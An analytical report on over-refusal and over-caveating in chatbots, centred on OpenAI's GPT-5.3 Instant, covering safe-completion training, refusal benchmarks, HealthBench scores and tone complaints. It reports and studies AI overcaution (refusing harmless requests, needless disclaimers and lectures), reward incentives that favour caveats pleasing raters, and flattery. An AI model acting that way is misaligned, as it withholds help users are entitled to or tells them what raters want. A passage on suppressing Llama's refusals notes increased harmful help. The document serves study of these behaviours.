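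In the other case, a user asks for a joke about a chef plotting to murder a restaurant critic. If the model ends with "Of course, violence is never the answer", it is over-caveating and close to giving a moral lecture. Leaving that line out would not lead any reader to make a worse decision. The line also does more damage here than in a factual answer, because a joke depends heavily on its ending.

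Now suppose the user names a real colleague as the victim in the joke and plans to pin it to the office noticeboard. The model would be right to mention that the colleague might take it as a threat. The user may not have thought of that, just as the person writing the angry email may not have thought about the next morning. Both versions of the joke request contain the word "murder", so a model that reacted only to the word would treat them alike and get one of them wrong.

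## Why models over-caveat and how it can be measured

The usual methods for training a model to refuse dangerous requests can also make it needlessly cautious. A model that becomes cautious when a request for a joke contains the word "murder" probably learned this in post-training, even if its developers didn't intend it.

### How models learn too much caution

Developers train a model on many harmful requests paired with the replies they want, which have traditionally been refusals. Harmful requests often contain words like "weapon", "kill" and "target". These words are easier for the model to learn than the harm developers want it to recognize, and relying on them gives the right result on most of the training examples. The model can then mistake a harmless request for a harmful one, such as when a programmer asks how to kill a frozen process.

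Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, found mistakes of this sort when they tested 21 open-weight models. Meta's Llama-3-8B refused to help with a free-speech website for debatable content. When a user wrote about being proud to be Jewish, it replied that it couldn't give a response that people might see as discriminatory. Al Hasan and Biswas think over-refusing models react to surface signs of risk instead of working out what the person wants.

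*Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts* (Wuhrmann, Stein and colleagues, 2026) reports that earlier research found that too many safety examples make a model refuse harmless requests.

Ratings can make the problem worse, whether they come from people or from a reward model (a second model that predicts what score a reply deserves). An unsafe answer gets a much heavier penalty than an irritating one, if the rater minds the irritation at all. Suppose the penalty for an unsafe verdict is 100 times the penalty for a pointless disclaimer. Adding the disclaimer then improves the expected score whenever it lowers the chance of that verdict by more than one percentage point. "For educational purposes only" doesn't make an answer any safer, but it might make a hurried rater slightly more comfortable with it. The rater also reads the line only once, while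 a regular user may see it every day. OpenAI hasn't published the penalties it uses, so it's hard to say how strong this effect is in ChatGPT.

Kim and Kumar (2026) argue in *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* that reasoning only partly fixes this. A model that thinks first could work out that the programmer isn't planning to kill anyone, but they argue that the reasoning is often a "rubber stamp" for a reply the model was going to give anyway. They gave four open-weight models 1,000 harmful prompts. The models rarely explored a harmful line of thought, and when they did, their final answers tended to become harmful as well. A model like that has no good way to consider a harmful reading of a request and then reject it.

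### Safe-completion training

OpenAI changed its approach to refusals with GPT-5. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025), written entirely by OpenAI employees, describes the old method as a yes-or-no decision about the user's request. The paper illustrates how badly this could go with two requests to o3 for the same details of a circuit for igniting fireworks material. One read like an engineering problem, and o3 answered it in full. The other sounded a little more suspicious, and o3 wrote only that it couldn't help.

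Safe-completion training looks at the answer instead of the request. It has two stages:

1. OpenAI gives a reasoning model a request together with the relevant safety policy, and records its reasoning and answer. After filtering out unsafe answers, OpenAI trains the new model to produce the same reasoning and answer without seeing the policy. The model learns to choose between a direct answer, a partial answer at a safe level of detail, and a refusal that suggests something else.
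2. The new model writes its own answers, and reward models score each one from 0 to 1 for safety (*s*) and for helpfulness (*h*). The reward is the product, *r* = *h* × *s*.

An answer that clearly breaks the policy gets *s* = 0 and no reward, however helpful it is. A bare refusal is safe but gets little reward because it is unhelpful. The most helpful answer that stays within the policy gets the highest reward.

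OpenAI tested this by training two versions of a model that differed only in their safety training, one on safe completions and the other on refusals. Human reviewers compared their replies to 2,000 ChatGPT prompts related to illicit behavior. They rated the safe-completion version more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained version more helpful in 30%. They rated 90% of the safe-completion version's replies safe, compared with 87% of the refusal-trained version's. In a larger, automatically graded test, helpfulness rose most on malicious requests, where the safe-completion version offered cautions and alternatives instead of a flat refusal. The gain on benign requests was small.

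This training may have turned refusals into partly helpful answers full of caveats. OpenAI hasn't said so, but there are some reasons to suspect it.

The helpfulness score includes what Yuan and colleagues call indirect helpfulness. When a full answer would break the policy, the model can earn reward by warning the user, explaining the risks and suggesting something safer. This is sensible for a dangerous request, but if the model mistakes a harmless request for a dangerous one, it has learned to respond with the kind of text that ChatGPT users complained about.

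The multiplication can also favor caution in borderline cases. Suppose, using invented scores, that a direct answer gets 0.9 for helpfulness but only 0.8 for safety, because the safety grader gives it some chance of being unsafe. Its reward is 0.72. A vaguer answer with a warning might get 0.75 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, for a reward of 0.75. Training would then favor the vaguer answer.

GPT-5's published reply to the fireworks request is also suggestive. It opens with what the model can't help with, tells the user to follow the regulations and work under a licensed professional, and gives a circuit template with symbols but no numbers. GPT-5.2 Instant's archery reply had much the same structure.

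On the other hand, the formula gives a caveat no advantage when the request is plainly safe. The answer gets 1 for safety with or without the warning, so adding one lowers the reward if the helpfulness grader penalizes it as clutter. Safe-completion training should therefore cause over-caveating mainly where the safety score is uncertain or the helpfulness grader gives higher scores to answers with warnings. Yuan and colleagues ran their experiments on reasoning models rather than Instant models, and they didn't count caveats.

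Safe-completion training probably contributed to the problem, but this is far from established. Other researchers have been moving in the same direction as OpenAI. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a growing body of work on training models to add explanations and safer alternatives to their refusals. The added text is welcome only when the model was right to hold back.

Microsoft's *OpenAI gpt-5.3-chat (preview)* (2026), a catalogue page for the version sold through Microsoft's cloud service, contains one hint about how OpenAI trained GPT-5.3 Instant. Microsoft writes that the release used specialized datasets and "refined response strategies" to improve emotional intelligence and mental health conversations. This might explain some of the change in tone, but Microsoft doesn't mention fewer refusals or caveats. The page also isn't very reliable. It lists a training data cutoff of October 2024,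 ten months earlier than the one OpenAI gives, and part of its safety section is about the much older o1 models.

### Two error rates and one threshold

A model that is too cautious fails people with safe requests, and one that isn't cautious enough helps people do harm. Measuring this takes two rates:

- **Needless caution:** the share of safe requests that get a refusal or a caveat they didn't call for.
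- **Harmful help:** the share of harmful requests that get unsafe help.

Al Hasan and Biswas use nearly the same pair, except that they count only refusals on safe requests.

In a simplified picture, a model gives each request a risk score and becomes cautious when the score passes some threshold, though real models may not work this way. Some harmless requests look riskier than some harmful ones, so no threshold separates them perfectly. A lower threshold catches more harmful requests but also makes the model cautious with more harmless ones, and a higher threshold does the reverse.

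The numbers in this example are invented. Of a million chats, 10,000 (1%) are harmful and 990,000 are safe.

| Threshold | Safe chats that get needless caution | Harmful chats that get unsafe help |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 5%, or 49,500 | 2%, or 200 |
| Middle | 2%, or 19,800 | 5%, or 500 |
| High | 0.5%, or 4,950 | 15%, or 1,500 |

With the low threshold, the model is cautious in 59,300 chats, and 83% of those are harmless. The share is this high, even though the model treats 95% of safe chats correctly, because safe chats are so much more common than harmful ones.

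Moving from the low threshold to the middle one spares 29,700 harmless users a lecture and produces 300 more harmful answers, or 99 people spared for each extra harmful answer. Moving from the middle threshold to the high one spares only about 15 people for each extra harmful answer. Whether either move is worthwhile depends on how serious the harm is. It might be reasonable to accept one more nasty joke to spare 15 people a lecture, but not one more working bomb.

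This explanation applies less well to caveats than to refusals. A refusal can stop the model from giving harmful help but a warning can't, so in principle a developer could remove needless caveats without increasing harmful help. But the same learned estimate of risk may produce both caveats and refusals, in which case training against either would weaken the other.

The trade-off also holds only if the model gets no better at telling safe requests from harmful ones. Models differ a lot in this ability. Across 21 models, Al Hasan and Biswas found almost no correlation between how often a model refused safe requests and how often it gave harmful help (*r* = −0.03). On one set of prompts, Llama-3-8B refused 11.12% of the safe ones and gave unsafe help on 0.30% of the harmful ones. DeepSeek-R1-7B refused only 0.26% of the safe prompts but gave unsafe help on 29.71% of the harmful ones. Qwen-2.5-7B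 did well on both, with rates of 0.80% and 0.16%, while Airavata-7B, an Indian model, did badly on both, with 40.70% and 11.70%.

So a model can be annoying without being safe. Each model could still face its own trade-off, as the threshold picture suggests, but a developer can improve the model's judgment instead of just moving the threshold. OpenAI's researcher claimed this kind of improvement in saying that GPT-5.3 Instant understood context better. Checking that claim would require both error rates for each of GPT-5.2 Instant and GPT-5.3 Instant.

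### How researchers test for over-refusal

Researchers collect requests that sound dangerous but are safe, send them to a model and count the refusals. Another language model usually does the counting, because there are too many replies for people to read.

Researchers still run two older tests, XSTest and OR-Bench, whose pattern later tests followed. XSTest has 250 handwritten safe prompts. Wuhrmann and colleagues consider it largely solved by current models, so a good score in 2026 means little. OR-Bench, from 2024, has more than 80,000 automatically generated prompts. Its harder subset consists of prompts that particular models refused, so the results depend on which models were used to select them.

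Newer tests cover narrower situations, and their results vary widely. *AOR-Bench* (2026) tests models that take audio input. Qwen3-Omni refused 48.8% of the harmless requests and MiMo-V2-Omni refused 45.4%. All the models refused less on average when given a written description of the background, which supports the idea that understanding context better reduces over-refusal.

Models now rarely refuse medical questions outright. *HealMed* (2026) tested four commercial models on open-ended medical questions in nine languages. GPT-5.4 refused 0.06% of the questions and GPT-4o 0.44%, mostly in Swahili and Zulu. None of the four models refused any question in English.

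SpeechMap, a volunteer project, tracks whether models will help people write about controversial subjects such as politics. In a post that appears to predate GPT-5.3 Instant, it ranked OpenAI 16th out of 19 AI developers. The post also reports that the score of the reasoning version of grok-4-fast rose from 77.5% to 94.1% after xAI changed the model's system prompt to reduce refusals. A developer can evidently change how often a model refuses without retraining it.

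Other researchers have tried to remove over-refusal through training. Kim and Kumar rewarded a model for exploring harmful ideas in its reasoning and for ending with a safe answer. They hoped that a model that had thought through the bad interpretation of a request would be better at judging whether it applied. A single combined reward for the whole reply made the reasoning increasingly harmful and the answers to harmless requests less helpful. Rewarding the reasoning and the answer separately solved this. Their model, SEAR, is tiny by current standards, with 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), but they report that it had the best balance between safety and over-refusal among open models of its type and size.

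Fewer refusals don't always mean more good answers. *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026) used GPT-5.1 to grade an older model's replies to 200 safe prompts. The model refused 19.5% of them after ordinary fine-tuning and 14.5% after training with ACTOR, a method for reducing over-refusal. The paper counted a reply as useful only if it avoided a needless refusal and scored at least 4 out of 5 for both helpfulness and correctness. Useful replies rose from 68.5% with ordinary fine-tuning to 72.5% with ACTOR. The remaining replies, 12% and 13% respectively, weren't refusals but scored too low to count as useful.

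### Why refusal tests miss caveats

Caveats come with an answer, so a test that only records whether the model answered can't detect them. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) uses OR-Bench's three labels: direct answer, direct refusal and indirect refusal. A full answer with four paragraphs of warnings doesn't fit any of them well, and a grader would probably label it a direct answer. The grading instructions in *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) explicitly count a request as fully answered "even if framed with warnings".

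*Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) uses a cruder method, calculating how likely a model is to produce any of a list of stock refusal phrases. The list includes "I cannot", "No," and "I am not sure that it's", so a model could look like it was refusing when it was answering a yes-or-no question or admitting doubt. The method would also miss an answer that began "Yes, I can help" and then lectured the user for a page.

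Wuhrmann and colleagues show how much this can matter at Switzerland's Federal Supreme Court, which uses AI models to draft translations and summaries. The court's criminal cases include detailed accounts of violence and sexual abuse. A disclaimer in a translated ruling is worse than clutter because court staff could see it as an attempt to influence how they view the case.

The researchers took 100 disturbing passages from public rulings and turned them into 5,200 requests in four languages. They sent each request three times to five open-weight models. Three other models judged every reply for refusals and, separately, for disclaimers, with the majority deciding. These were the results for translation:

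| Model | Refusals | Disclaimers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 6.4% | 9.4% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 7.0% | 0.0% |
| Apertus 70B | 0.2% | 8.1% |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.2% | 26.5% |

Gemma would score almost as well as Qwen on a test that counted only refusals, but it added a disclaimer to more than a quarter of its translations, and to 41.2% of those into English. GPT-OSS, an open-weight model from OpenAI, refused more often than any other model tested but never added a disclaimer.

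The researchers then altered Llama's internal workings to suppress refusals. Averaged over translation and summarization, refusals fell from 6.8% to zero, but disclaimers fell only from 7.9% to 5.1%. This means refusals and caveats are partly separate behaviors, at least in Llama. The change also made the model much more likely to help with harmful requests.

About 27% of the variation in the results came from chance, since the same request didn't always get the same kind of reply. Another weakness of OpenAI's one-reply examples is therefore that the reply shown may not be typical.

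Counting disclaimers still doesn't show which ones are needless. *DelusionEval* (2026), a study of how chatbots respond to delusional beliefs, classed 5.4% of replies as refusals and 6.5% as disclaimers. Disclaimers were most common, at 22.2%, in the part of the test about endorsing delusions, where a caution may be what the user needs. The Swiss test avoids this problem because a translator should not add warnings to a court ruling. For most ChatGPT questions, someone has to judge whether each caveat is needed.

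### The missing figure

OpenAI wrote in its announcement that GPT-5.3 Instant "significantly reduces unnecessary refusals", but neither the announcement nor the system card includes refusal or caveat figures to support this. This is the biggest gap in the evidence for the release's main claim.

The safety scores in the system card measure how often a model avoids giving an answer that breaks OpenAI's policy. A model that refused every request would get a perfect score, so these scores can't show how much a model over-caveats.

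Outside researchers haven't filled the gap either, though one study came close. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 200 harmful prompts on 16 models, including one it calls GPT-5.3. The paper cites the system card for GPT-5.3 Instant, so this is presumably the same model, but the researchers used it through an API, not ChatGPT. It failed to do what the user asked in 87.5% of cases, compared with 88.0% for GPT-5. That is mildly reassuring about whether the model helps with harmful requests, but the test included no safe requests, so it couldn't measure needless refusals.

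The researchers also recorded how the models refused:

| Share of refusals that... | GPT-4o | GPT-5 | GPT-5.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apologize | 94% | 40% | 4% |
| Call the request or its intent wrong | 4% | 55% | 61% |
| Offer some other help | 4% | 52% | 85% |
| Actually provide other help | 7% | 66% | 39% |

When GPT-5.3 refused, it was at least as judgmental as GPT-5, although OpenAI had promised less moralizing. The share of refusals that were judgmental rose from 55% to 61%, which could easily be chance with only about 175 refusals from each model. The fall in refusals that provide other help is much too large to be chance. Safe-completion training is supposed to encourage such help, so OpenAI may have changed that training, perhaps to make refusals shorter.

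These findings don't directly contradict OpenAI. The company promised less moralizing before useful answers, while the findings concern refusals of harmful requests. Li and colleagues also didn't test GPT-5.2 Instant, the model OpenAI was comparing against.

OpenAI could easily have run a proper test. It would have sent the same safe requests to both Instant models, several times each, and counted refusals and needless caveats separately. It would also have sent harmful requests, to check whether any improvement had made the model less safe. If needless caveats had fallen from 10% of replies to 5%, about 430 safe requests per model would have been enough to detect the change four times out of five. At GPT-5.3 Instant's API price, one set of replies from both models would have cost less than $10, assuming 600 tokens per reply. Most of the expense would have been paying people to decide which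 caveats were needless.

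## Hedging that should stay in health answers

Health questions are difficult for a model that OpenAI trained to add fewer caveats, because honest medical answers are often uncertain. A hedge is warranted when it accurately describes how uncertain the answer is or identifies a fact that would change it. Hedges that only protect the speaker do neither and could be added to almost any answer.

HealthBench, OpenAI's test of health conversations, includes a user who demands a definitive cause for a headache but refuses to give more information. A self-protecting reply might be, "I'm not a doctor and can't diagnose you. Headaches have many causes, so please consult a healthcare professional." This is true, but it doesn't help the user decide whether to rest or call an ambulance.

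A reply with warranted hedges might read, "It's probably a tension headache, because that's the most common kind, but I can't be sure without knowing more. Get emergency help if it came on suddenly and severely, or if you also have confusion, weakness on one side, or a fever with a stiff neck." Deleting the hedges would leave "It's a tension headache", which is more direct but would be dangerously wrong for a few of the people asking.

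*OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) shows how a medical assistant called DR. INFO handled the same request. The assistant first declined to diagnose and called a professional evaluation essential, much like the self-protecting reply, and then gave a longer assessment.

### "I'm not a doctor" and "see a doctor"

"See a doctor today if the fever goes above 39°C" gives the user something to act on. "I'm not a doctor" only describes the model, and "Always consult a professional", with no reason or deadline, is barely better.

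Explicit disclaimers had almost disappeared before GPT-5.3 Instant. In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) tested models released between 2022 and 2025 on 500 medical questions. The share of answers with a "not a doctor" disclaimer fell from 26.3% in 2022 to 0.97% in 2025, although the 2022 figure comes from a single model, GPT-3.5 Turbo. GPT-4.5, the newest OpenAI model they tested, never included one.

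Sharma and colleagues think this is dangerous because people may mistake a fluent answer for a clinician's advice. They want every medical answer to include a disclaimer adapted to how serious the case is. The worry is reasonable, but a disclaimer that comes with every answer can't help a user tell a good answer from a bad one. Adapting the disclaimer to the case would help, and would make it more like a warranted hedge.

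Generic referrals are still very common. *Curbside Chatbots* (2026) examined 35,055 answers from 41 models to questions about mental health treatment. 85% of the answers advised consulting a professional, and 11% said the model wasn't qualified to give medical advice. Even when a clinician was asking, 66% of answers recommended consulting a professional. Some of those clinicians may have needed a specialist, but many of these referrals look automatic.

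### How HealthBench scores an answer

HealthBench tests a model by having it write the next reply in each of 5,000 realistic health conversations. OpenAI developed it with 262 physicians from 60 countries, according to Inspect Evals' *HealthBench*, a guide to running the test. The physicians wrote a separate rubric for each conversation. Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench* puts the total at 48,562 criteria. Another language model decides which criteria a reply meets.

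Inspect Evals gives the example of a woman with type 2 diabetes who is afraid of starting insulin. These are the points for her conversation:

| What the reply does | Points |
|---|---|
| Explains why doctors prescribe insulin | +5 |
| Explains how to monitor it safely | +7 |
| Addresses the fear of needles | +6 |
| Advises consulting a healthcare provider about dosing | +4 |
| Makes up clinical information | −8 |
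| Gives an overly complex explanation | −2 |

The score is the points earned divided by the positive points available. A reply that does everything right gets 22 out of 22, and leaving out the advice about dosing would lower that to 18, or 82%. So HealthBench can penalize a model for dropping a caveat if the physicians thought the conversation needed it.

OpenAI also reports results on two subsets. HealthBench Hard has 1,000 conversations that are difficult for models. HealthBench Consensus has 3,671 conversations and uses only 34 criteria, which physicians validated as important.

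Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, found that physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases about whether a reply met those criteria. The rate was 30.0% for seeking context, 25.8% for emergency referrals and 19.2% for hedging, so doctors apparently agree more easily on whether a model admitted uncertainty than on whether it should have asked another question.

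### Slightly lower scores at launch

In the launch system card, OpenAI compared GPT-5.3 Instant with its predecessor:

| Test | GPT-5.2 Instant | GPT-5.3 Instant |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 55.4% | 54.1% |
| HealthBench Hard | 26.8% | 25.9% |
| HealthBench Consensus | 95.8% | 95.3% |
| Average answer length | 2,101 characters | 2,140 characters |

OpenAI gave no margins of error, but Inspect Evals did for its own runs of other models on 250 conversations. Adjusting those margins to the size of the full benchmarks suggests that chance would typically shift the gap between two models by about 0.6 points on HealthBench and 1.3 points on HealthBench Hard. The new model's 1.3-point drop on HealthBench is probably real but small, while its 0.9-point drop on Hard could easily be chance.

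More surprisingly, GPT-5.3 Instant's health answers were slightly longer than before, even though OpenAI advertised a model with fewer caveats. Either OpenAI hadn't removed many caveats from health answers, or the model had added other text in their place.

### What improved and what got worse

OpenAI listed the consensus criteria on which the score had moved by more than two points:

| Behavior | Change from GPT-5.2 Instant |
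|---|---|
| Seeking context when important information is missing | +4.4 |
| Hedging when the uncertainty is irreducible | +4.0 |
| Accuracy when relevant local healthcare context is unclear | −5.5 |
| Seeking context before referral | −10.1 |

Uncertainty is irreducible when nothing the user could add would settle the question. Nobody can tell a person with newly diagnosed migraines which preventive drug will work for them, so an honest answer has to hedge. Missing context and ambiguous wording create reducible uncertainty. If someone asks whether ibuprofen is safe with "my blood pressure pills", naming the pills would clear up much of the doubt, so the model should ask which pills they are or explain how the answer depends on them.

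At launch, GPT-5.3 Instant did better than its predecessor on the physicians' criteria for hedging. This is the best evidence against the worry that a model trained to drop disclaimers would also drop honest statements of doubt.

The largest change was for the worse, at −10.1 in both editions of the system card, but OpenAI described it differently in each. In the PDF edition, it wrote "poorer emergency-triage behavior, especially around when to seek context before referral". Triage means deciding how urgently someone needs care. In the web edition, which seems to be the later text despite its earlier date, it wrote only "poorer behavior in seeking context before referral". The milder wording is accurate, but a reader could take "referral" to mean an appointment with a specialist and miss that the model had become worse at handling possible emergencies.

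HealthBench has 482 conversations about emergency referrals. *Native Probability Outputs for Clinical Triage* (You, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) used the 453 that physicians had placed clearly in one category. In 139 the user needed emergency care, in 134 they didn't, and in 180 it depended on something they hadn't mentioned. When it depends, HealthBench accepts a reply that asks for the missing fact or one that covers the likely possibilities, such as "If the pain spreads to your arm or jaw, call an ambulance now."

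A model can fail these conversations by sending everyone to the emergency department or by reassuring everyone. OpenAI didn't specify which mistake GPT-5.3 Instant made more often, but results from a later OpenAI model offer a weak clue. You et al. asked GPT-5.6 Luna, with reasoning turned off, to classify the same conversations. It got 69 of the 180 wrong, and in 63 of those it chose immediate emergency care. If GPT-5.3 Instant erred in the same direction, it was too cautious, the opposite of what people feared from a model with fewer caveats.

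If OpenAI's figure covers roughly those 180 conversations, the model did worse on about 18 of them. That would be a large change to get by chance on one criterion, but OpenAI picked out the biggest changes among 34 criteria, so its list is more likely to include flukes. There is at least as much reason for caution about the four-point gains.

The fall in accuracy over local context matters when, for example, a user asks what to do about a high fever and doesn't mention where they live. "Rest and drink fluids" may be fine in Norway but dangerous in a region with malaria. One sentence would fix the answer: "If you live in or have recently visited an area with malaria, get tested today." OpenAI also softened the wording of this item. In the PDF, local context "matters but remains unclear", while on the web it "may be pertinent but is not obvious".

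### An outside test of triage

Eight days before the launch, *Nature Medicine* published a study of ChatGPT Health, a consumer tool OpenAI had introduced in January. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* reports that the tool may fail to direct users to emergency care in a significant number of serious cases. The study found that it underestimated the urgency of 51.6% of emergencies.

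Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, put the study's 60 basic cases to six models, including GPT-5.3 Instant. These were its results:

| How the model got the case and answered | Acceptable urgency |
|---|---|
| Original exam-style prompt, answer includes a letter | 81.7% |
| Patient-style message, answer in prose | 74.2% |
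| Patient-style message, answer is one letter | 86.7% |

GPT-5.3 Instant scored lowest of the six on prose answers. In that format, it scored 65.8% when the patient described only symptoms and 82.5% when the message included data such as lab results. This fits the weakness OpenAI found when facts are missing, but the researchers didn't test GPT-5.2 Instant on these cases, so the results can't confirm a decline from that model.

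Part of the low prose score comes from how the test handled warranted hedges. Across all six models, 60% of prose answers advised emergency care only if a condition was met, such as a glucose reading above 250. The graders scored only the main recommendation, so for a possible diabetic emergency they marked "get seen today, and go to the emergency department if your ketones are high" as not urgent enough. A physician who reviewed two of the disputed answers considered both safe.

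### Shorter answers and recalculated scores

GPT-5.3 Instant's health answers became shorter only after the launch. In the GPT-5.5 Instant system card, OpenAI recalculated the older models' scores with an updated version of the test and adjusted them for length. The unadjusted scores are in parentheses:

| Test | GPT-5.2 Instant | GPT-5.3 Instant | GPT-5.5 Instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 50.6 (51.5) | 49.6 (47.9) | 51.4 (50.9) |
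| HealthBench Hard | 23.3 (23.5) | 20.2 (17.8) | 22.9 (21.3) |
| HealthBench Consensus | 94.9 (94.9) | 94.6 (94.5) | 94.7 (94.6) |
| HealthBench Professional | 35.7 (38.3) | 32.9 (33.8) | 38.4 (40.7) |

HealthBench Professional is a separate test of 525 cases in which clinicians ask the questions, according to *InclusionMed* (2026). GPT-5.3 Instant's adjusted score on that test was 2.8 points lower than its predecessor's.

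OpenAI adjusts for length because a longer answer has more chances to meet a criterion. It ran several of its models at different verbosity settings to estimate how many points the extra text was worth. The formula is:

adjusted score = raw score − *p* × (length − 2,000) / 500

The penalty *p* for each 500 characters over 2,000 is 2.99 points on HealthBench, 3.92 on HealthBench Hard, 0.20 on HealthBench Consensus and 1.47 on HealthBench Professional. Answers shorter than 2,000 characters get a bonus.

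GPT-5.3 Instant's HealthBench answers averaged 1,724 characters, 276 below the reference length. The length adjustment therefore added about 1.7 points (2.99 × 276/500), raising its score from 47.9 to 49.6. It subtracted 0.9 points from the score of GPT-5.2 Instant, whose answers were longer. The gap between the models shrank from 3.6 points to 1.0, so most of it was what OpenAI would expect from the difference in length. On HealthBench Hard and Professional, gaps of about three points remained after the adjustment.

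The size of the length penalty can determine whether a model's score improves. *MeditronFO* (2026) reports that medical training raised one model's HealthBench score by 10.0 points but made its answers 1,810 characters longer. A penalty of 1.47 points per 500 characters reduced the gain to 4.6 points, and the 2.99-point penalty OpenAI uses for HealthBench would have eliminated it. Adjusting for length can also reverse rankings. In the *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026), a medical model scored above GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 on HealthBench Hard before the adjustment and below both after it.

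### Did removing caveats lower the scores?

The launch results can't show that removing caveats made the health answers worse. HealthBench doesn't count caveats, and OpenAI changed other things about the model at the same time. The two clearest declines were in seeking context before referral and in allowing for local conditions. A model could do badly on both even if it ended every answer with "consult a professional".

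The shortening after launch is more suspicious. Between the two system cards, GPT-5.2 Instant's answers stayed about the same length, but its raw HealthBench score fell by 3.9 points, presumably because OpenAI had updated the test. GPT-5.3 Instant's answers became 416 characters shorter, and its score fell by 6.2 points, 2.3 more than GPT-5.2 Instant's. At OpenAI's usual rate, losing that much text should lower the score by about 2.5 points. The extra fall is therefore about what ordinary shortening would produce, and that removes some useful material along with the padding.

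Cutting only useless caveats should have raised the adjusted scores. Deleting a 100-character disclaimer that no criterion requires would leave the raw score unchanged and add 0.6 points to the adjusted one. In the diabetes example, deleting equally short advice about insulin dosing would lower the raw score by 18 points, and the length adjustment would restore only 0.6. GPT-5.3 Instant's adjusted scores were lower than its predecessor's on all four tests, so its answers had probably lost some content that physicians wanted. That content could have been hedges, but it could just as well have been explanations or instructions.

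OpenAI's May results don't break the scores down by criterion, so it is unknown whether the four-point gain in hedging remained after the answers became shorter.

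## Tone and assumptions about the user

OpenAI used the word "cringe" for faults in the tone of GPT-5.2 Instant, which reassured people who hadn't asked for reassurance, guessed at their feelings, and gave them commands such as "Stop. Take a breath." SiliconANGLE noted that the company didn't define the word, but the complaints and examples in the announcement make its meaning fairly clear. Such a tone can annoy people even when the facts are right, as when a health answer tells someone to calm down.

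All of these depend on an assumption about the user. "You're not broken" comforts only someone who was worried about being broken, and it can insult anyone else.

Cringe is different from warmth and flattery. When OpenAI made GPT-5 warmer in August 2025, it described warmth as "small acknowledgements" such as "Good question", or a brief mention of the user's circumstances where relevant. It defined sycophancy as excessive flattery that can feel insincere. Suppose a user writes, "My manager rejected my report. How should I restructure it?" These invented replies show the differences:

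| Kind of reply | Example |
|---|---|
| Unrequested reassurance | "This doesn't make you a failure." |
| Guess about feelings | "I can tell that you're crushed." |
| Command to calm down | "Stop. Take a breath." |
| Warmth | "Good question. Start with your main recommendation." |
| Flattery | "Your report sounds brilliant. Your manager missed the point." |

If the user also said that they hadn't slept for days and couldn't see a way forward, the model should respond to that before discussing the report. It could ask whether they were safe and suggest someone to call. Even "take a breath" might help a person who has just said they are having a panic attack. The model therefore has to judge whether the user has given it a reason to use such phrases, so OpenAI couldn't solve the problem by banning a list of them.

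### Complaints about GPT-5.2

TechRadar's *ChatGPT 5.2 branded a 'step backwards' by disappointed early users* reports that Reddit users were calling GPT-5.2 "boring" and "too corporate" less than a day after its release in December 2025. By March, the best-known complaint was that ChatGPT comforted people too much. Entrepreneur's *ChatGPT's New Update Will 'Reduce the Cringe' Factor* reports that users felt "infantilized" when they wanted information and ChatGPT assumed they were panicking. They disliked its reminders to "stop spiraling", and some canceled their subscriptions. Hall writes in *OpenAI releases GPT-5.3 Instant update to make ChatGPT less 'cringe'* that the formulaic replies had become a source of memes.

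Other users missed the warmth of earlier models. In *Please don't retire GPT-5.1 Thinking*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, one user wrote that many people valued GPT-5.1 for its emotional support and warm, consistent tone. In another thread, *The model is getting better technically, but worse experientially*, a user found the dialogue less natural and engaging. Someone replied that OpenAI had introduced GPT-5.2 as a model for "professional knowledge work", which might explain the change.

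A model can be both too corporate and too comforting if it gives everyone the same reassurance, just as call center staff can sound impersonal when they read sympathetic lines from a script. The people who missed GPT-5.1 seem to have wanted responses specific to them rather than stock phrases like "you're not broken."

These complaints don't show how common the problem was. People who are happy with a chatbot have less reason to post about it, and some of the forum users were discussing Thinking models. Data Phoenix also says cancellations were "reportedly" happening, but gives no number.

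### Where the style may have come from

OpenAI hasn't explained how GPT-5.2 Instant acquired this manner. One possible source is the October 2025 update that trained GPT-5 Instant, with guidance from mental health experts, to recognize distress. OpenAI wanted the model to de-escalate conversations and point people to crisis resources where appropriate, in language that "feels supportive and grounding". "Take a breath" fits that description well, since grounding in therapy means bringing a distressed person's attention back to the present, often through slow breathing.

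A model that learns to comfort people in distress can end up comforting too many others. Distress, like harmful intent, is uncommon in everyday questions, so even a small error rate could mean that most of the people the model comforts don't need it.

OpenAI's push for a warmer personality may also have contributed. It made the August change because users had found GPT-5 too reserved and professional. A model that has learned to acknowledge people's circumstances could easily overdo it, especially when a message includes few details about those circumstances.

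Samaa TV's *OpenAI finally fixes ChatGPT's annoying calm down tone* suggests a legal motive for the tone. OpenAI was facing lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT had harmed people's mental health, including cases involving suicide. The connection is the outlet's inference, not something OpenAI said, but a company facing such lawsuits would have good reason to prefer too much comfort to too little.

GPT-5.1 came out a month after the October update, and its fans praised it for emotional support, which makes it less likely that the October training was the main cause. OpenAI may have strengthened the training for GPT-5.2, or something else may have changed. The October training could plausibly explain phrases like "take a breath", but there is no direct evidence that it did.

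### The San Francisco example

OpenAI illustrated the new tone with the question "why can't i find love in san francisco". Both models mostly blamed the city, citing ambitious careers, people who soon move away, and dating apps. These are the main differences in tone and length:

| Part of the reply | GPT-5.2 Instant | GPT-5.3 Instant |
|---|---|---|
| Opening | "you're not broken, and it's not just you" | Many people struggle, usually not because "there's something wrong with them" |
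| Later reassurance | "None of those mean you're unlovable" | "You might not be the problem" and "Not a personal failure" |
| Claims about the user | Suggests possible causes, such as too narrow a social circle | Says the user wants authenticity and depth, and is "moving to New York soon" |
| Length | About 340 words | About 480 words |

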